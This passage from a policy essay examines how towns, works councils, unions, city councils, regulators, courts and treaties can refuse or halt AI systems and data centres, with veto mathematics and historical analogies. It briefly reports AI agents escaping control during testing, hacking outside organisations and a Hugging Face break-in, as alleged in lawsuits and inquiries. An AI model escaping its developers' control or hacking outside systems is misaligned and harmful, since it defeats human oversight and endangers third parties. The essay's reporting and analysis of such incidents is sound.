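One town's refusal may only move a data centre elsewhere, but if enough towns refuse, companies may run out of convenient sites. Frontier training needs many chips in buildings with a lot of power, so companies without enough sites would have to train smaller models or wait longer between them. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials who want to stop or slow construction, argues that the buildout "is not inevitable" and that companies depend on quick, easy approvals.

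Heatmap's figures give this argument some support. The $260 billion of cancellations seems like a serious loss compared with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend on data centres and AI in 2026. The two numbers are not directly comparable, though, because a cancelled project's budget might have covered several years of construction, and its developer may since have spent the money elsewhere.

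Local bans have delayed only a small share of planned data centre capacity. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, the bans were holding up 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that companies expected to bring online in 2027. Many bans probably cover places where nobody was about to build.

This comparison leaves out projects that developers abandoned without a formal ban, and effects on later years. Data centres due to open in 2027 mostly have their sites already, and Heatmap finds that proposals are most likely to fail at an early stage. The refusals of 2026 might therefore reduce supply mainly from 2028 onwards. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025, before the recent wave of refusals, were late, though opposition was not necessarily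 the cause.

Even a real shortage of data-centre capacity might not slow frontier training much. Data centres also run chatbots, video services and ordinary business software, and a company short of capacity could cut those before its most important training run. It could also pay more for existing sites or build abroad. So far the evidence suggests that local refusals make data centres slower and more expensive to build, but not that they have delayed a frontier model. Statewide halts like those in New York and Texas could have more effect, because a developer cannot avoid them by moving to another county.

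A shortage of data centres would also be a crude safety measure, because it would hold back medical models along with dangerous ones, and a company could not end it by proving that its next model was safe. People who want all frontier development to slow down may accept that, but a shortage would do very little for those who want affected people to judge particular systems.

### Whether benefits buy consent from poor places

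A town that cannot afford to repair its school may accept a data centre that a rich suburb would reject. If developers know this, they will take the noise and pollution to the places that need the money most. FAS points out that low-income communities and communities of colour already bear a disproportionate share of the harm from data centres. On this view, developers use benefit agreements to exploit a town's poverty and present the result as consent.

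Forbidding community benefit payments would not repair a poor town's school. A poor town that can refuse a data centre and negotiate payment for accepting one is better off than a town that gets a data centre with no say and no money. Compensation is also reasonable because the town bears the local burden, while most of the people who use the computers live elsewhere. In Festus, the developer must offer to buy homes within 1,000 feet of the site from owners who want to leave. This gives some residents an individual option to leave, which a collective vote cannot provide.

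A community benefit agreement is more open to the charge of buying consent when the town could not really have refused the project. In November 2025, Lancaster was largely choosing between a data centre with $20 million and the same data centre without the money. The city had good reason to accept, but its signing the agreement is poor evidence that residents wanted the data centre.

Other towns give the developer more than they receive in community benefits. Cedar Rapids will get $18 million for its community fund and give the developer a tax rebate worth about $529 million. The city may still gain overall, because it expects the project to generate up to $1 billion in property taxes before the rebate and might have lost the project without the rebate. But residents who heard only about the $18 million would be misled about the deal.

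Payments can also make it harder to object later. Under Warrenton's agreement, the county sheriff's department would receive $45 million over 15 years and the emergency services $30 million. Officials who depend on that money have a reason to overlook problems at the site. A one-off payment, or a fund that would survive the data centre's closure, would leave them freer to enforce the rules.

A payment also does not show that everyone agreed. FAS advises coalitions to leave out "intractable opponents", along with people who would support the project without any agreement. This is sensible advice for reaching a deal, but it excludes the people most opposed to the project from the negotiations. A public vote on the finished terms would at least include them.

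A town can accept payment only for burdens that fall on its own residents. It cannot consent on behalf of the customers of a foreign bank that criminals attack using a model trained in the town. If the town's refusal were the only obstacle to deploying a dangerous model, the developer could offer to build a school in return for approval, and the bank's customers would lose their protection without receiving anything.

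## Existing powers to refuse an AI system

Some groups can already refuse an AI system. Their powers come from labour law, union contracts, city budgets, privacy law and the courts, and most are older than frontier AI. A town's power to refuse a data centre is different because it blocks a building, regardless of what software would have run there.

| Who decides | What they can block | What enforces a refusal |
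|---|---|---|
| A German works council, then a conciliation committee | Software at one employer that could monitor staff | Labour court injunctions |
| A trade union, through its contract | The uses of AI that the contract restricts | Arbitration; the threat of a strike |
| An elected city council | City agencies' use of a surveillance technology | Control of contracts; in some cities, lawsuits by residents |
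| A national privacy regulator | Use of personal data from people in that country | Fines |
| A judge | Practices that break the law | Court orders and penalties |

### Works councils in Germany

Employees elect a works council to represent them at their workplace, separately from any trade union. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, even if the employer does not plan to use it that way.

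Much workplace AI falls under this rule because it records who did what. The law firm CMS's guide *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* gives the example of meeting minutes written by Microsoft's Copilot, which show who made each remark. Even the employers' association Südwesttextil tells textile companies in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025) that introducing an AI system usually requires the council's agreement.

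If the council refuses, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a neutral chair casts the deciding vote if they remain split. The committee's decision then takes the place of an agreement. A council can therefore hold up an AI system until it gets acceptable terms, such as a promise not to use the system's records to dismiss anyone, but it cannot block the system if the committee sides with the employer. If the employer goes ahead without an agreement or a committee decision, a labour court can order it to stop.

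The power protects workers from surveillance much better than from layoffs. If an employer plans to replace half its staff with AI, the council can insist on negotiations and compensation for those laid off, but it has no comparable right to block the plan.

The first court decision on works councils and ChatGPT went against the council. A medical technology company had let its employees use ChatGPT at work through private accounts they paid for themselves. The works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court for a temporary injunction to prohibit this (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024), and the court refused in January 2024. Bird & Bird's *Erstes Urteil zu Rechten des Betriebsrats bei Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz* explains that the court saw no risk of the employer monitoring employees, because they used the tool voluntarily and only through a browser.

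The result might well have been different if the company had bought the accounts and could see how each person used them. The ruling left the council with no say over the information ChatGPT's provider could collect about the employees' work, because the council's power concerns monitoring by the employer.

Two later rulings, neither specifically about AI, affect how far a council can use its power. A regional court in Hesse held that councils have no enforceable codetermination right over data protection, so a conciliation committee cannot impose rules on it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law*. Loschelder's *Newsletter Arbeitsrecht* (2026) reports a September 2025 Federal Labour Court ruling on a council's attempt to enforce an injunction against a municipal hospital group. The court held that courts must interpret an injunction's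 text to determine what it forbids. A council that wants to stop a particular AI tool therefore has good reason to get the tool named in the injunction.

It is hard to know how often works councils have blocked AI, because conciliation committees meet in private and most disputes end in an agreement that never reaches a court. Fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have a works council. The German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) does not seem to think the present law is enough. Its *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) describes the introduction of AI in German companies as often problematic and calls for new codetermination rules.

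### Union contracts

American unions have no general right to refuse AI, so they have to bargain for one. The Writers Guild of America won restrictions in 2023 after striking for almost five months. Under that year's contract, film and television studios could not require a writer to use AI, had to disclose any AI-generated material they gave a writer, and could not use such material to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios could still generate scripts with AI, but the contract removed much of the financial reason to do so.

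Video game performers won stronger powers after a strike that ended in 2025. An employer needs a performer's consent to make a digital replica of her voice or likeness, and during a strike she can suspend her consent to the replica's use in new material. This power to suspend resembles a termination right, although each performer holds it individually.

Contracts can also require notice, which gives a union time to object. The union contract at the news company Politico required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI that would significantly affect journalists' work. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract by introducing AI-written live summaries of political events and a tool that produced reports for subscribers. But the summaries had appeared in 2024, more than a year before the ruling.

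These restrictions bind only the employers that agree to them. About one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and many union contracts do not mention AI. A studio's contract with its writers also does not stop an AI company from releasing the model, or someone outside the industry from writing scripts with it.

### City councils and surveillance technology

More than twenty American cities and counties have passed ordinances that require elected officials to approve surveillance technology before the police or another agency uses it. Santa Clara County, California, passed the first in 2016. Typically, the agency publishes a policy for using the technology and an assessment of its effects, residents comment on both, and the council votes. In some cities, residents can sue if an agency ignores the rules. In 2019, San Francisco also banned city agencies from using facial recognition.

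Councils have mostly approved what the police wanted, often with conditions. In 2025, a commission of Oakland residents advised against a $2.25 million contract for cameras, but the council approved it that December. The ordinances are also easy to weaken. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters allowed the police to use a new technology for up to a year before the city's legislators had approved a policy for it.

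The clearest refusals of 2025 and 2026 concerned cameras from Flock Safety, an American company. Its software reads number plates and recognises vehicles by features such as colour and make, and police forces can search one another's records. Many residents objected when they learned that searches were helping federal agents enforce immigration law. NPR counted at least 30 places that had switched off their cameras or cancelled their contracts between the start of 2025 and February 2026. They include Austin, Texas; Cambridge, Massachusetts; and Santa Cruz, California. This is a small share of Flock's thousands of customers.

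A city's decision to reject a system was sometimes not enough to remove it. Denver's council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension of the city's contract for Flock cameras in May 2025, but the mayor kept them running under a free extension that did not need the council's approval. Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract that August, but Flock put back some of the cameras it had removed. The city formally demanded that the company take them down and covered them in the meantime.

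Denver, Austin and Evanston used their power as customers rather than a special surveillance ordinance, which suggests that control of the contract matters more than a separate approval procedure. A city can stop buying an AI system, but it has much less control over a shop's cameras or those in the next town, which still record its residents when they drive through.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

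A privacy regulator in the EU can refuse an AI system for a whole country, because the General Data Protection Regulation lets national authorities restrict or ban a company's use of personal data. On 30 March 2023 Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy the next day.

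On 11 April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data in training, state a valid legal basis for doing so, and ask users their age. It also had to let people object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected or deleted. Some of these rights had to cover people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI made enough changes for the service to return on 28 April. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the earlier violations, and the company challenged the fine in court.

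The order made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for four weeks and led to new rights for users there and some non-users. But it did not require OpenAI to retrain or withdraw the underlying model, and the service continued in other countries.

The Garante's second case began on 28 January 2025, when the regulator asked DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, what data its chatbot collected and where the company stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the answer wholly insufficient and on 30 January ordered the companies behind the service to stop processing Italian users' data.

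DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. But the company had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, so anyone in Italy could still download it and run it without sending data to China. A company that gives its model away and denies the regulator's authority over it has much less reason to negotiate than OpenAI, which wanted Italian customers.

The Garante made these decisions, not the Italians affected by either system. Parliament elects the authority's four board members. Anyone can complain to the authority, and can go to court if it fails to deal with the complaint, but no group of complainants can require it to suspend a service. It can also act only on personal data grounds, so it would have little basis for stopping a chatbot that respected everyone's privacy but helped criminals attack banks.

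### What the EU and Californian laws let people stop

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some uses of AI, such as most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. It also comes closer than privacy law to letting a model be refused. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make the developer of a general-purpose model reduce the model's risks, restrict its availability in the EU, or withdraw it from the EU market.

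Affected people cannot use that power themselves. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. Ordinary people can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act and demand an explanation of some decisions that high-risk AI systems contribute to. The Act also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, but this does not give the workers a right to refuse it.

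The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, which could matter for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, where the main model was an internal prototype. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to a report that the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies.

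California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, gives nobody the power to block a model's release. It mainly requires large developers to disclose their safety methods and report serious incidents, which members of the public can also report. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. In 2024 the governor vetoed a stronger bill that would have forbidden developers to release models with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm.

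The Act also prevents cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, can refuse to buy OpenAI's products for its own agencies, but it cannot let its residents veto a model over the risk that it will help someone build a weapon.

### Asking a court for a halt

Without a law that forbids dangerous releases, plaintiffs have sued under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. A public nuisance, such as polluting a river, interferes with rights that a community shares. Three sets of plaintiffs have asked for orders restricting the development of new models, while California wants an order that would change how OpenAI develops and tests them.

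| Plaintiff | Defendants | Order sought |
|---|---|---|
| Florida (sued in June 2026) | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | No new OpenAI models without outside oversight |
| Eight states (October) | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values |
| Four nonprofits (12 November) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division | No development or deployment of more capable systems |
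| California (16 November) | OpenAI | An end to the practices alleged to be unlawful and to the public nuisance |

Florida's case is the furthest along. It began as a suit over ChatGPT's safety, especially for children. A federal judge returned it to Florida's courts in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, the state's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction, which would also keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion was still pending in mid-November (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It resumed at the start of October, having made both decisions itself.

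The nonprofits' suit is the broadest. The consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

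Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own statements, including a warning in Anthropic's filing to prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. The plaintiffs argue that companies that cannot reliably control their models have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

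Warnings from executives are good evidence that the companies take the risk seriously, but the nonprofits must also show that developing these models breaks the law. They must also establish their right to sue, which under the Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it spent resources countering the practice. Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from the companies by 13 November, the day after the nonprofits sued.

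California can sue OpenAI without showing a loss of its own, and its suit concerns events that have already happened. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is seeking court orders, penalties of $2,500 per violation, and the surrender of any profits from the practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

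OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the state wins, a judge could impose conditions on testing, which a veto over public release would not cover. But the state accepts in its complaint that AI can bring large benefits if companies develop it safely, so a ruling would probably make testing stricter rather than end it.

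### Whether any of these powers reaches a worldwide release

The powers that groups have used each cover a workplace, an industry, a city or a country, and nearly all concern a particular use or service. A works council can keep Copilot from recording its members' meetings, and Italy could suspend ChatGPT for Italians, but neither could stop Microsoft or OpenAI from serving everyone else. The European Commission's power over models is broader, but it applies only within the EU.

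A refusal in one place can change a product elsewhere. On 25 April 2023, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI let users worldwide keep their conversations out of its training data. The timing suggests that pressure from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, contributed, although other regulators and business customers had similar concerns. A company is most likely to extend such a change to other countries when one version of a product is cheaper to maintain than two.

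An American court could go further, because it can give orders to the company itself. Most of the developers the nonprofits sued are headquartered in California. If a judge there forbade OpenAI to deploy a new model, the order could keep the model from customers in Kenya as well as in San Francisco. No plaintiff has yet won such an order.

Even then, a judge applying California law would decide. The Kenyan nurse whose hospital wanted the model would have no vote, and neither would the Californians in whose name the attorney general sued. Some affected people want the opposite result. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to slow down development together, which they allege illegally restrains competition.

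## What happens when many communities each hold a veto

When a works council or a city refuses an AI system, everyone else can still accept it. But if one community could veto a model's release for everybody, every other affected community could claim the same power, and the developer would need them all to agree. Hansson's worry that a single objector could stop any large project applies to communities as well as individuals.

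### The odds of unanimous agreement

Suppose each of *n* communities agrees to a release with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all of them agree is *p*ⁿ. If each community is 95% likely to agree, the chance that all agree is about 49% with 14 communities and 0.6% with 100. For an even chance with 100 communities, each would have to be 99.3% likely to agree.

Real communities don't decide independently, because they read the same news and safety reports. For example, a laboratory might test the model first, with a 90% chance of finding no serious fault. Each community is then 99% likely to agree if the laboratory finds no serious fault, but only 59% likely if it finds one. A community's overall chance of agreeing is still 95%, but the chance that all 100 agree rises to about 33%. If all communities always decided the same way, the chance would be 95% however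 many there were.

| Number of communities | Independent decisions | Decisions influenced by one safety test | Identical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 86% | 95% |
| 14 | 49% | 78% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 33% | 95% |

Shared information therefore helps a great deal, but not enough. Even if a model had passed the test, there would be only a 37% chance that all 100 communities would agree to its deployment.

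A looser rule would block the release only if at least ten of the 100 communities objected, so a few scattered objections could not stop it. If the communities decide independently, about five object on average and the release goes ahead about 97% of the time. If they respond to the safety test, the release goes ahead about 90% of the time. It almost always goes ahead when the laboratory has found no fault, and is almost always blocked when the laboratory has found one.

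But the five or so communities that object usually get the model anyway. Each has lost its own veto and can block the model only if nine others join it. This matters little if the objectors share the general worries about the model and weigh them differently, but much more if the model gives dangerous medical advice in a language that only three of the communities speak. Those three have the strongest claim to refuse, but they will struggle to find seven allies because the others do not share the risk.

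### The cost of protecting a minority

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock studied how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, they compare two costs from the viewpoint of one person choosing the rule.

We can draw a graph whose horizontal axis shows how many members must agree to a decision, from one to all of them. One curve shows how much the person expects to lose from decisions that go against her. It starts high because, if any single member can order the town to repair a road, each will order repairs to his own street and make everyone pay. The curve falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero at unanimity, where she can refuse anything that harms her.

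The other curve shows the cost of reaching agreement, which starts low and climbs steeply near unanimity. The best rule for her is the one with the lowest total of the two costs. Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that without the cost of reaching agreement, there would be no rational case for accepting anything less than unanimity.

The cost of agreement climbs so steeply because each person gains bargaining power. When only 60 people out of 100 must agree and one of them asks for too much, the others can turn to someone else. When all 100 must agree, nobody can be replaced, so each person's consent becomes what Buchanan and Tullock call "a monopoly of an essential resource". Buchanan and Tullock also count the value of agreements that never happen as part of the cost. For a medical AI system, that would include the benefits lost to patients who go without it.

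The best rule also depends on how bad the harm could be. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could ruin them. Their example is a town that lets an owner change how land is used only if nearly all the neighbouring owners accept it. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, describes a version in which 20% of the owners can block the change. A stubborn owner then has a reason to accept fair compensation, since she may fail to find enough allies and end up with nothing. Requiring ten of 100 communities to object before an AI deployment is blocked would discourage holdouts in the same way.

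One weakness of their theory as a guide to AI vetoes is that its curves assume people choosing a rule cannot tell who will lose under it. Speakers of a small language often can, and they have good reason to reject a rule that most other people would find sensible.

The other weakness concerns the size of the group. Buchanan and Tullock would enlarge it only while the harm to outsiders outweighs the difficulty of including them. That points to a county for a hospital's model, and to the whole world for a model that could help criminals attack any bank. But they also note that people whose values differ sharply find it hardest to agree and are the most afraid of being outvoted. For this reason, Buchanan and Tullock would leave more to private choice. For a frontier model, that would mean the developer decides, which is what advocates of a veto object to.

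### Holdouts and the right to be paid

Some veto holders refuse because they want a higher price. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, imagine a town whose 100,000 residents would each pay $100 for a park, or $10 million in all. The land belongs to 1,000 owners who each value their plot at $8,000, so the park is worth $2 million more than the land. But if every owner asks for $10,001, the total exceeds $10 million and the town gives up, although every owner would have gained from selling at $9,000.

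The legal scholar Michael Heller built a wider theory on this kind of failure. In what Heller (1998) calls an anticommons, a resource goes to waste because too many people can exclude one another from it. This is the opposite of a commons, such as an open fishery, where people take too many fish because nobody can exclude anyone else. Heller's example of an anticommons was Moscow after communism, where many shops stood empty while the kiosks on the pavement outside were full of goods.

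Sawers (2010), in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, thinks other causes explain Moscow's kiosks better. A kiosk needed a smaller investment than a shop, which mattered because credit was scarce, and taxes, corruption and organised crime all discouraged larger businesses. If Sawers is right, Moscow is poor evidence that vetoes leave resources idle, though the incentive to hold out remains.

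An anticommons could arise if different groups controlled different things an AI system needed. Suppose a hospital's model needs the approval of a nurses' union, a patients' association, the county council and an Indigenous nation whose health records helped to train it. Even if each asked for a reasonable fee, the four fees together might exceed what the model is worth to the hospital.

Calabresi and Melamed would sometimes deal with holdouts by changing the kind of right people have. A property rule lets the owner refuse any offer, which they describe as giving the seller "a veto". A liability rule lets someone take or damage what the owner has if they pay a price set by a court or public agency. Governments use a liability rule when they buy land compulsorily for a road. Private developers usually lack that power, so some hide their plans by buying land through "dummy" buyers, according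 to a FindLaw article. An AI company that had to notify communities before a release could not hide its plans this way.

A right to compensation, unlike a veto, stops holdouts from blocking a project, but it also overrides people who sincerely object. In Calabresi and Melamed's article, one owner wants $12,000 for his land, although his neighbours sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be bluffing, or he may love the place, and officials have no reliable way to find out. Under compulsory purchase, he usually gets the market price either way.

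A court could put a fair price on a data centre's noise or a worker's lost wages, but it would have much more trouble pricing the exposure of a people's sacred knowledge, because they object to the use itself.

Calabresi and Melamed also discuss rights that the law forbids people to sell, partly because a sale can harm third parties in ways that nobody can value objectively. Such a ban would suit a veto over a system that endangered people outside the community. The community could refuse the system or demand better safeguards, but it could not accept a new school in return for its approval.

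### The Polish parliament

The usual historical example cited against vetoes is the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth. Under the *liberum veto*, any member of its parliament, the Sejm, could block a law and end the whole session. Between 1573 and 1763, about a third of roughly 150 sessions passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. In the eighteenth century, foreign powers bribed members to use it. Gebei (2025) still lists the veto among the causes of the state's paralysis.

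Other historians think this story is too simple. In the University of Oxford's *When is a Parliament not a Parliament?*, Robert Frost accepts that the Sejm went through a deep crisis in the eighteenth century, but he considers the veto no more absurd than the filibuster in the US Congress. The Sejm sought unanimity because its members came with instructions from local assemblies, and it reformed itself in 1791.

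Lewandowska-Malec (2025) notes that nobles saw the veto as their strongest guarantee of free speech. According to the 2012 doctoral thesis *The Curious Evolution of the "Liberum Veto"*, republicans first embraced it to resist a king's illegal plans to strengthen the monarchy. Their opponents then copied the tactic for selfish ends, and gridlock followed.

The veto of 1652 became the symbol of this problem. According to the Polish magazine Teologia Polityczna, other members hoped the objector would change his mind, but nobody could find him. After almost two days the speaker closed the session without passing anything. A community's veto over AI could avoid this failure by requiring the objector to give reasons and negotiate before a deadline. A whole town would also be harder to bribe than one man, though a small committee acting for the town might be just as easy.

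### When bargaining can rescue agreement

A community that rejects a first offer may accept a better one, but the *p*ⁿ calculation counts every refusal as final. If nine in ten of the communities that would have refused agree after negotiation, each community's chance of agreeing rises from 95% to 99.5%, and the chance that all 100 agree rises from 0.6% to about 61%.

Buchanan and Tullock are inconsistent about whether unanimity leads to paralysis. In one chapter they call agreement "almost impossible" in a large group. In *The Costs of Decision-Making* they argue that rational people, however many there are, will eventually find a bargain that captures all the available gains, but may waste a great deal of time and money reaching it. For a frontier model, that agreement may come too late, because the model could be obsolete after two years of negotiation.

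Bargaining works best when people object to something the developer can change. A county that fears a hospital model's errors might accept the model if it were tested locally and a doctor checked every decision. The developer must still gain from the deal after paying for these concessions, and the community needs a way to enforce them.

Payments can create new holdouts. If a company pays $1 million to the first community that refuses, the other 99 have a reason to refuse as well. The company could avoid this by offering every community the same payment per resident and declining to raise it. Communities would then gain nothing by pretending to object. But those facing unusually heavy harm would get too little, so the company would need a separate, independent assessment for them.

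Dividing one large decision into small ones can also help. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of two people trading apples for coconuts. If they trade a little at a time, each exchange leaves less to bargain over, and neither gains much by being stubborn. A developer could similarly ask to use a model for six months in one clinic, then in a whole hospital, then across the county, though it could not release open weights in stages like this.

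In other cases bargaining is unlikely to succeed. A people that regards a use of its knowledge as sacrilege may find any offer of money insulting. Two communities may also set conditions that no single version of a chatbot can meet, as when one will accept it only if it answers teenagers' questions about contraception and the other only if it refuses to. And some veto holders may want the talks to fail. A patients' association that takes money from a rival developer could keep finding new objections until the rival had launched its own product.

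### Refusing only for oneself

The simplest way to avoid paralysis is to let each community refuse only for itself. If 100 communities are each 95% likely to agree, about 95 would get the system without having to wait for the rest. Neighbouring villages that disagree about gene-drive mosquitoes cannot do this, because the insects fly between them. But a company hosting an AI service can at least try to block it in places that have refused it.

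Companies do this by checking a customer's internet address, billing address or contract. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy in 2023, for example. A virtual private network can defeat a check on internet addresses by routing the connection through another country. The limit works better on a hospital, which signs a contract and has fixed premises, than on a teenager with a phone. Companies can also keep separate versions for communities whose conditions conflict, but neither separate versions nor customer checks work for models with open weights.

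Even a perfect block would keep out only the service, because many of a model's effects reach people who never use it.

| Harm | Would a local refusal prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A hospital's model makes mistakes about local patients | Yes, for patients treated at that hospital |
| Pupils come to rely on an AI tutor | At school, but perhaps not at home |
| Local firms lose business to rivals that use the model | No, if the rivals are elsewhere |
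| Criminals use the model to attack a local bank | No |
| The model escapes human control | No |

A refusal could even leave a community worse off. Criminals elsewhere could use a model to find flaws in the software of a town's bank, and if the town had refused the model, the bank could not use it to find and repair those flaws first. The town could permit that one use and refuse the rest, which is a good reason to write vetoes over particular uses instead of whole models.

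### Competition between developers and between states

A refusal may also achieve little because someone else can supply a similar system. A veto on one company's model will mostly help that company's competitors. It would be fairer and more effective for the veto to cover a class of systems, such as any model used to decide which patients see a doctor first, whoever makes it.

The problem is harder between countries. An AI company may release its model from a country that gives communities no veto, just as a data centre developer can move from one county to the next. Governments may refuse to create a veto if they expect rivals to gain from it.

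*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents this fear as a prisoner's dilemma between two actors, such as the United States and China. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. If neither state races to build it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

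Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this picture is wrong. They argue that a race makes war, misuse and loss of control more likely, that these dangers threaten the winner too, and that building AGI first may not bring the military dominance that racers expect. The numbers in their example only rank the outcomes. If the dangers reduced the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5, a state would do better to hold back as long as the other did, but it would still want to race if it expected the other to race. The two states would then have to convince each other that they would hold back, which is easier than persuading either to act against its own interest.

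The objection that someone else will build it is weaker than it first appears, but it has some force when a rival is close behind. One estimate from 2026 puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If American communities blocked a release and a Chinese company published a comparable model seven months later, the veto would have delayed the arrival of such a model by seven months. Banks could use that time to repair their software. The delay would be much less useful to workers whose jobs the model could do.

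### What an international agreement would have to add

States could close some of these gaps by treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026), a workshop paper, considers an agreement between NATO's members and China that would cap the computing power used to train a model. It focuses mainly on how the limits would end, which most earlier proposals had neglected.

Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The member states would have to accept the conditions. If they could not agree, they might extend the treaty for two years or end it.

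A state could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. If a state outside the treaty started building one, the members would have time to respond before that state caught up.

This design brings back the problem of many vetoes. NATO has 32 members, so with China 33 states would have to agree on the conditions. If each were independently 95% likely to agree, the chance of all 33 agreeing would be only about 18%. Finke suggests that the agreement of a chosen subset might be enough, but that would put the remaining states in the same position as the overruled communities.

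When communities with vetoes disagree about a release, the model stays unreleased. Under Finke's treaty, by contrast, the limits would apparently lapse if states could agree on neither the conditions nor an extension, so a state that wanted to build more powerful AI could gain by refusing to agree.

The treaty would be weakly enforced. Finke assumes that members could not shut down one another's AI development and that a cheating state would mainly risk its reputation. Under other proposals, members would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any member could halt development by withholding its key. That would be much harder to ignore, but it would give every member a veto, including those with a grudge or a competing company to protect.

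As it stands, such a treaty would do almost nothing for a community that objected to a particular deployment. The cap applies to training, and Finke expects that systems at least as powerful as today's could still be deployed. To protect a local refusal, each member state would have to make its own companies respect refusals abroad. For example, if a Kenyan county turned down an American medical model, American law would have to stop the developer from supplying it there through a reseller.

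Countries would need a joint rule for open weights, since weights published in one country are available in all of them. Giving every community a veto over publication would bring back the 0.6% problem. A more workable treaty would set a common limit on risk and have an international body test models against it before publication. Communities could help set the limit and challenge the body's findings, but no single community could veto publication.

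States outside the treaty could still publish a dangerous model. Finke expects members to press these states to join, but assumes some would stay out and keep a smaller, though not negligible, ability to build frontier AI.

Members could also leave the treaty. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Under Finke's notice period, the Kenyan county could lose its protection four months after the American government decided to leave. Neither the county nor Kenya would have a vote on that decision under the treaty Finke describes.

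## Ending a deployment and what it costs

An objection to an AI system is much harder to act on after its release than before. If the county refuses the hospital chain's model before launch, nurses keep deciding which callers see a doctor first. Three years after launch, many of those nurses may have left, so ending the model's use could leave too few people to do that work.

### Four exit costs

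Exit cost is what people lose when a community refuses a deployment or ends one. It has four parts, which fall on different people.

| Exit cost | Who bears it | If the community refuses before release | If it terminates later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk investment | The developer and its investors | Training and testing | The same, plus the cost of installing and supporting the system |
| Lost service | Users | None | Work slows or stops until they find a replacement |
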